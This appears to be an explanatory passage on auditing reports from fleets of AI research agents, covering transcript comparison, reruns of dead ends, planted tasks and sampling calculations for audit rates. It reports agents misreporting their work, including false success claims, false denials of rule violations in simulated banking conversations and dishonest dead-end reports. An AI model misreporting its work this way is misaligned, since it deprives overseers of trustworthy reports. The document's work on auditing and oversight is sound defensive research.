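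These rates exclude incomplete outputs, and Xu and colleagues didn't study reports that understate finished work, so the intervention could have made some agents too cautious without the researchers noticing. MCAIR also needs access to the model's activations. A company running its own model has this access, but a customer using a closed model over the internet usually doesn't. The score doesn't identify which sentence is false, so someone still has to compare the report with the transcript.

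### Why "I tried this and it failed" is harder to audit

An agent that claims success usually leaves something to test. But an agent that worked hard and failed may leave the same files as one that did nothing, so the final state can't show whether a report of a failed attempt is honest.

The transcript can show that the agent made an attempt, but the auditor still has to decide whether the attempt was any good and whether it supports a conclusion as broad as the one in the report. Suppose an agent writes that a new training method doesn't work. It may have tested the method faithfully, tested a buggy implementation, or tested a much weaker version. All three produce a poor score, and in each case the agent may believe what it reported.

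Repeating an experiment is a better way to disprove the claim that a method can't work than to confirm it, because one success disproves the claim, while another failure might only repeat the original mistake.

Agents can also falsely deny having done something. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents in 3,120 simulated conversations, of which 287 contained a rule violation. Two model judges agreed that in 26.1% of these 287, the agent denied the action it had taken. Someone who read only the final message would have thought the agent had correctly refused. Explicit false claims of completion appeared in only 0.1% of all conversations. The scripted follow-up question was worded as if the agent had refused, which may have invited the denial, but an auditor should still check "I didn't do this" against the log.

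### Rerunning, requiring evidence and planting known answers

The most direct way to audit a dead end is to try the route again, but a lead has the resources to do this for only a few. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) recommends a quick plausibility check on every task. Its auditors repeat a calculation only if a number looks suspicious, they can't explain it by reading, and the rerun would take little time or compute. One agent reported that a protein and a strand of DNA shared a contact area of 47 square ångströms, where more than 1,000 would be normal. The auditors recognised a probable mistake in the units without running anything.

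That rule works less well for dead ends, because a weak attempt often produces a plausible failure. Some reruns should therefore be chosen at random. The agent doing the rerun should know what the first agent did and change whatever looks most doubtful, since an identical attempt mainly tests whether the first agent copied its score correctly.

Requiring evidence makes both kinds of report easier to audit. In *VeriGraph* (2026), an agent can attach a basic claim only to a result that exists in its running program, and can draw conclusions only from claims it has already made. This prevents the agent from citing a result it never produced, though it can still misinterpret a real one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only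 when the system required evidence before accepting a claim.

The most useful evidence about a failed attempt is a plan written beforehand. *rTaste* (2026) has research agents register an experiment before another model carries it out. An auditor then lists every difference between the plan and what ran, such as a smaller sample or a missing comparison, and decides whether it could have changed the result. Under the instructions, a null result is not a defect. A fleet could ask for the same evidence with each dead end: the plan, the log and the files from the attempt. An agent that can't supply them can still report its suspicion, but the fleet shouldn't record it as a tested dead end.

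A lead can also plant tasks whose answers it knows. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents research questions that human researchers have already answered in published papers. If an agent misses a published finding, its log can show whether it planned the wrong experiment or carried out the right one badly. Planted tasks let a lead measure how often agents report failure when a solution exists, which it can't do by reviewing real dead ends. If a fleet wrongly reports 8 of 20 solvable routes as dead ends, the lead has reason to doubt its other reports of failure about that much on problems of similar difficulty.

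Planted tasks need testing too. Before using the defects in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reading only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped reporting it once they removed it. Without the first check, an agent could fail the test for missing a defect that nobody could have found. Problems with known answers still tend to be easier than open ones, and an agent that recognises a published result may report it without doing the work.

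### How many reports to audit

This problem arose in distributed computing long before AI agents. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) notes that SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from space, gave out tasks more than once to catch false results. Duplicating every task makes the computation much less efficient. In *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013), the organiser instead verifies answers with some probability and otherwise accepts the majority answer. Random verification suits agent fleets well, but majority voting is a poor fallback when the agents are copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

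Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a false claim if nobody audits it and loses 9 if somebody does. If the chance of an audit is *q*, the claim's expected value is (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 10%. As with penalties in training, a negative expected value removes the incentive to make the claim, so auditing more than one report in ten is enough, provided that agents can't predict which reports the lead will choose.

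This assumes that every audit of a false claim exposes it. If an audit succeeds with probability *d*, then *qd* has to exceed 10%. At FaithDetector's 87%, the lead would have to audit about 11.5% of reports. If auditors catch only half of false claims, that rises to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the penalty affects the agent. A deployed model whose weights no longer change loses nothing when an auditor catches it, so audits deter mainly during training. In a working fleet, they are useful for finding false reports and estimating how common they are.

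For estimating how many reports are false, the number of random audits matters more than the percentage of reports audited. If a share *p* of all reports is false, the chance of finding none in 300 random audits is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so a lead that finds none can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, finding none in *n* audits puts the rate below about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

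Again, the auditors have to be reliable. If they catch 87% of false reports, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the rate of false reports below about 1.1%. Auditors can also flag correct runs by mistake. Mohammadi's larger model raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but Mohammadi calculates that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, almost half of its flags could be wrong.

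### An audit plan for 1,000 reports

Suppose a fleet has submitted 1,000 reports, of which 600 describe dead ends. As rough assumptions, an automatic check takes 1% of the resources of an original attempt, a comparison with the transcript takes 10%, and a rerun or planted task takes as much as an attempt. The lead could then combine the methods like this:

| Check | Number | Resources, in attempts | Main blind spot |
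|---|---|---|---|
| Files, tests and proofs | 1,000 | 10 | Work that no test covers |
| Report against transcript | 300 | 30 | Attempts that were faithful but poor |
| Reruns of dead ends | 30 | 30 | Mistakes that the rerun repeats |
| Planted tasks | 20 | 20 | Problems harder than the planted ones |
| Test of the auditors | 40 | 4 | Faults unlike the planted ones |

The total is 94 attempts, or about 9% of the original work. The lead should draw the 300 reports and the 30 dead ends at random. It can also check the most important reports, such as the winning result or a failure that made other helpers change course, but it should leave these extra checks out of the estimates.

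To test the auditors, the lead takes 20 carefully verified reports and changes one claim in a copy of each. It mixes all 40 versions in with the other reports and counts how often the auditors flag the altered copies and the originals. The difference shows whether the auditors can tell true reports from false ones. Mohammadi's experiment showed that the catch rate alone can't establish this.

People also have to check the claims the auditors flag. At nearly six claims per report, 300 reports contain about 1,700 claims. If 2% are unfaithful and the auditors are as accurate as FaithDetector, they will raise about 67 flags, of which about 30 will be correct. Checking the flags at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours. If a fifth of the claims are unfaithful, it would take about 55 hours, but a lead who finds reports that bad could stop early and send them back.

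If the auditors compare 300 of the 1,000 reports with the record and find no false ones, the lead can be 95% confident that the whole set contains at most eight, assuming the auditors miss nothing. If they find six, the best estimate is that another 14 are among the 700 they didn't compare, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 30. The lead should then look for what the six have in common, such as the same broken tool, and check every report that shares it.

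The reruns provide less information. If all 30 dead ends fail again, up to about 9% of the 600 could still be wrong, even assuming that a rerun always finds a working route if one exists. The fleet might therefore have closed as many as 55 good routes. Reducing the figure to 1% would take about 210 reruns, which would use more than twice the resources of the entire plan. It makes more sense to rerun the dead ends that rule out the most promising work.

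Each false report still has a 70% chance of not being compared with its transcript. The plan also can't detect an approach that nobody tried. Nor can it detect an error that the agents and their auditors share, so at least some auditors should run on a different model. Somebody should also compare the lead's final report with the helpers' transcripts as well as the lead's own.
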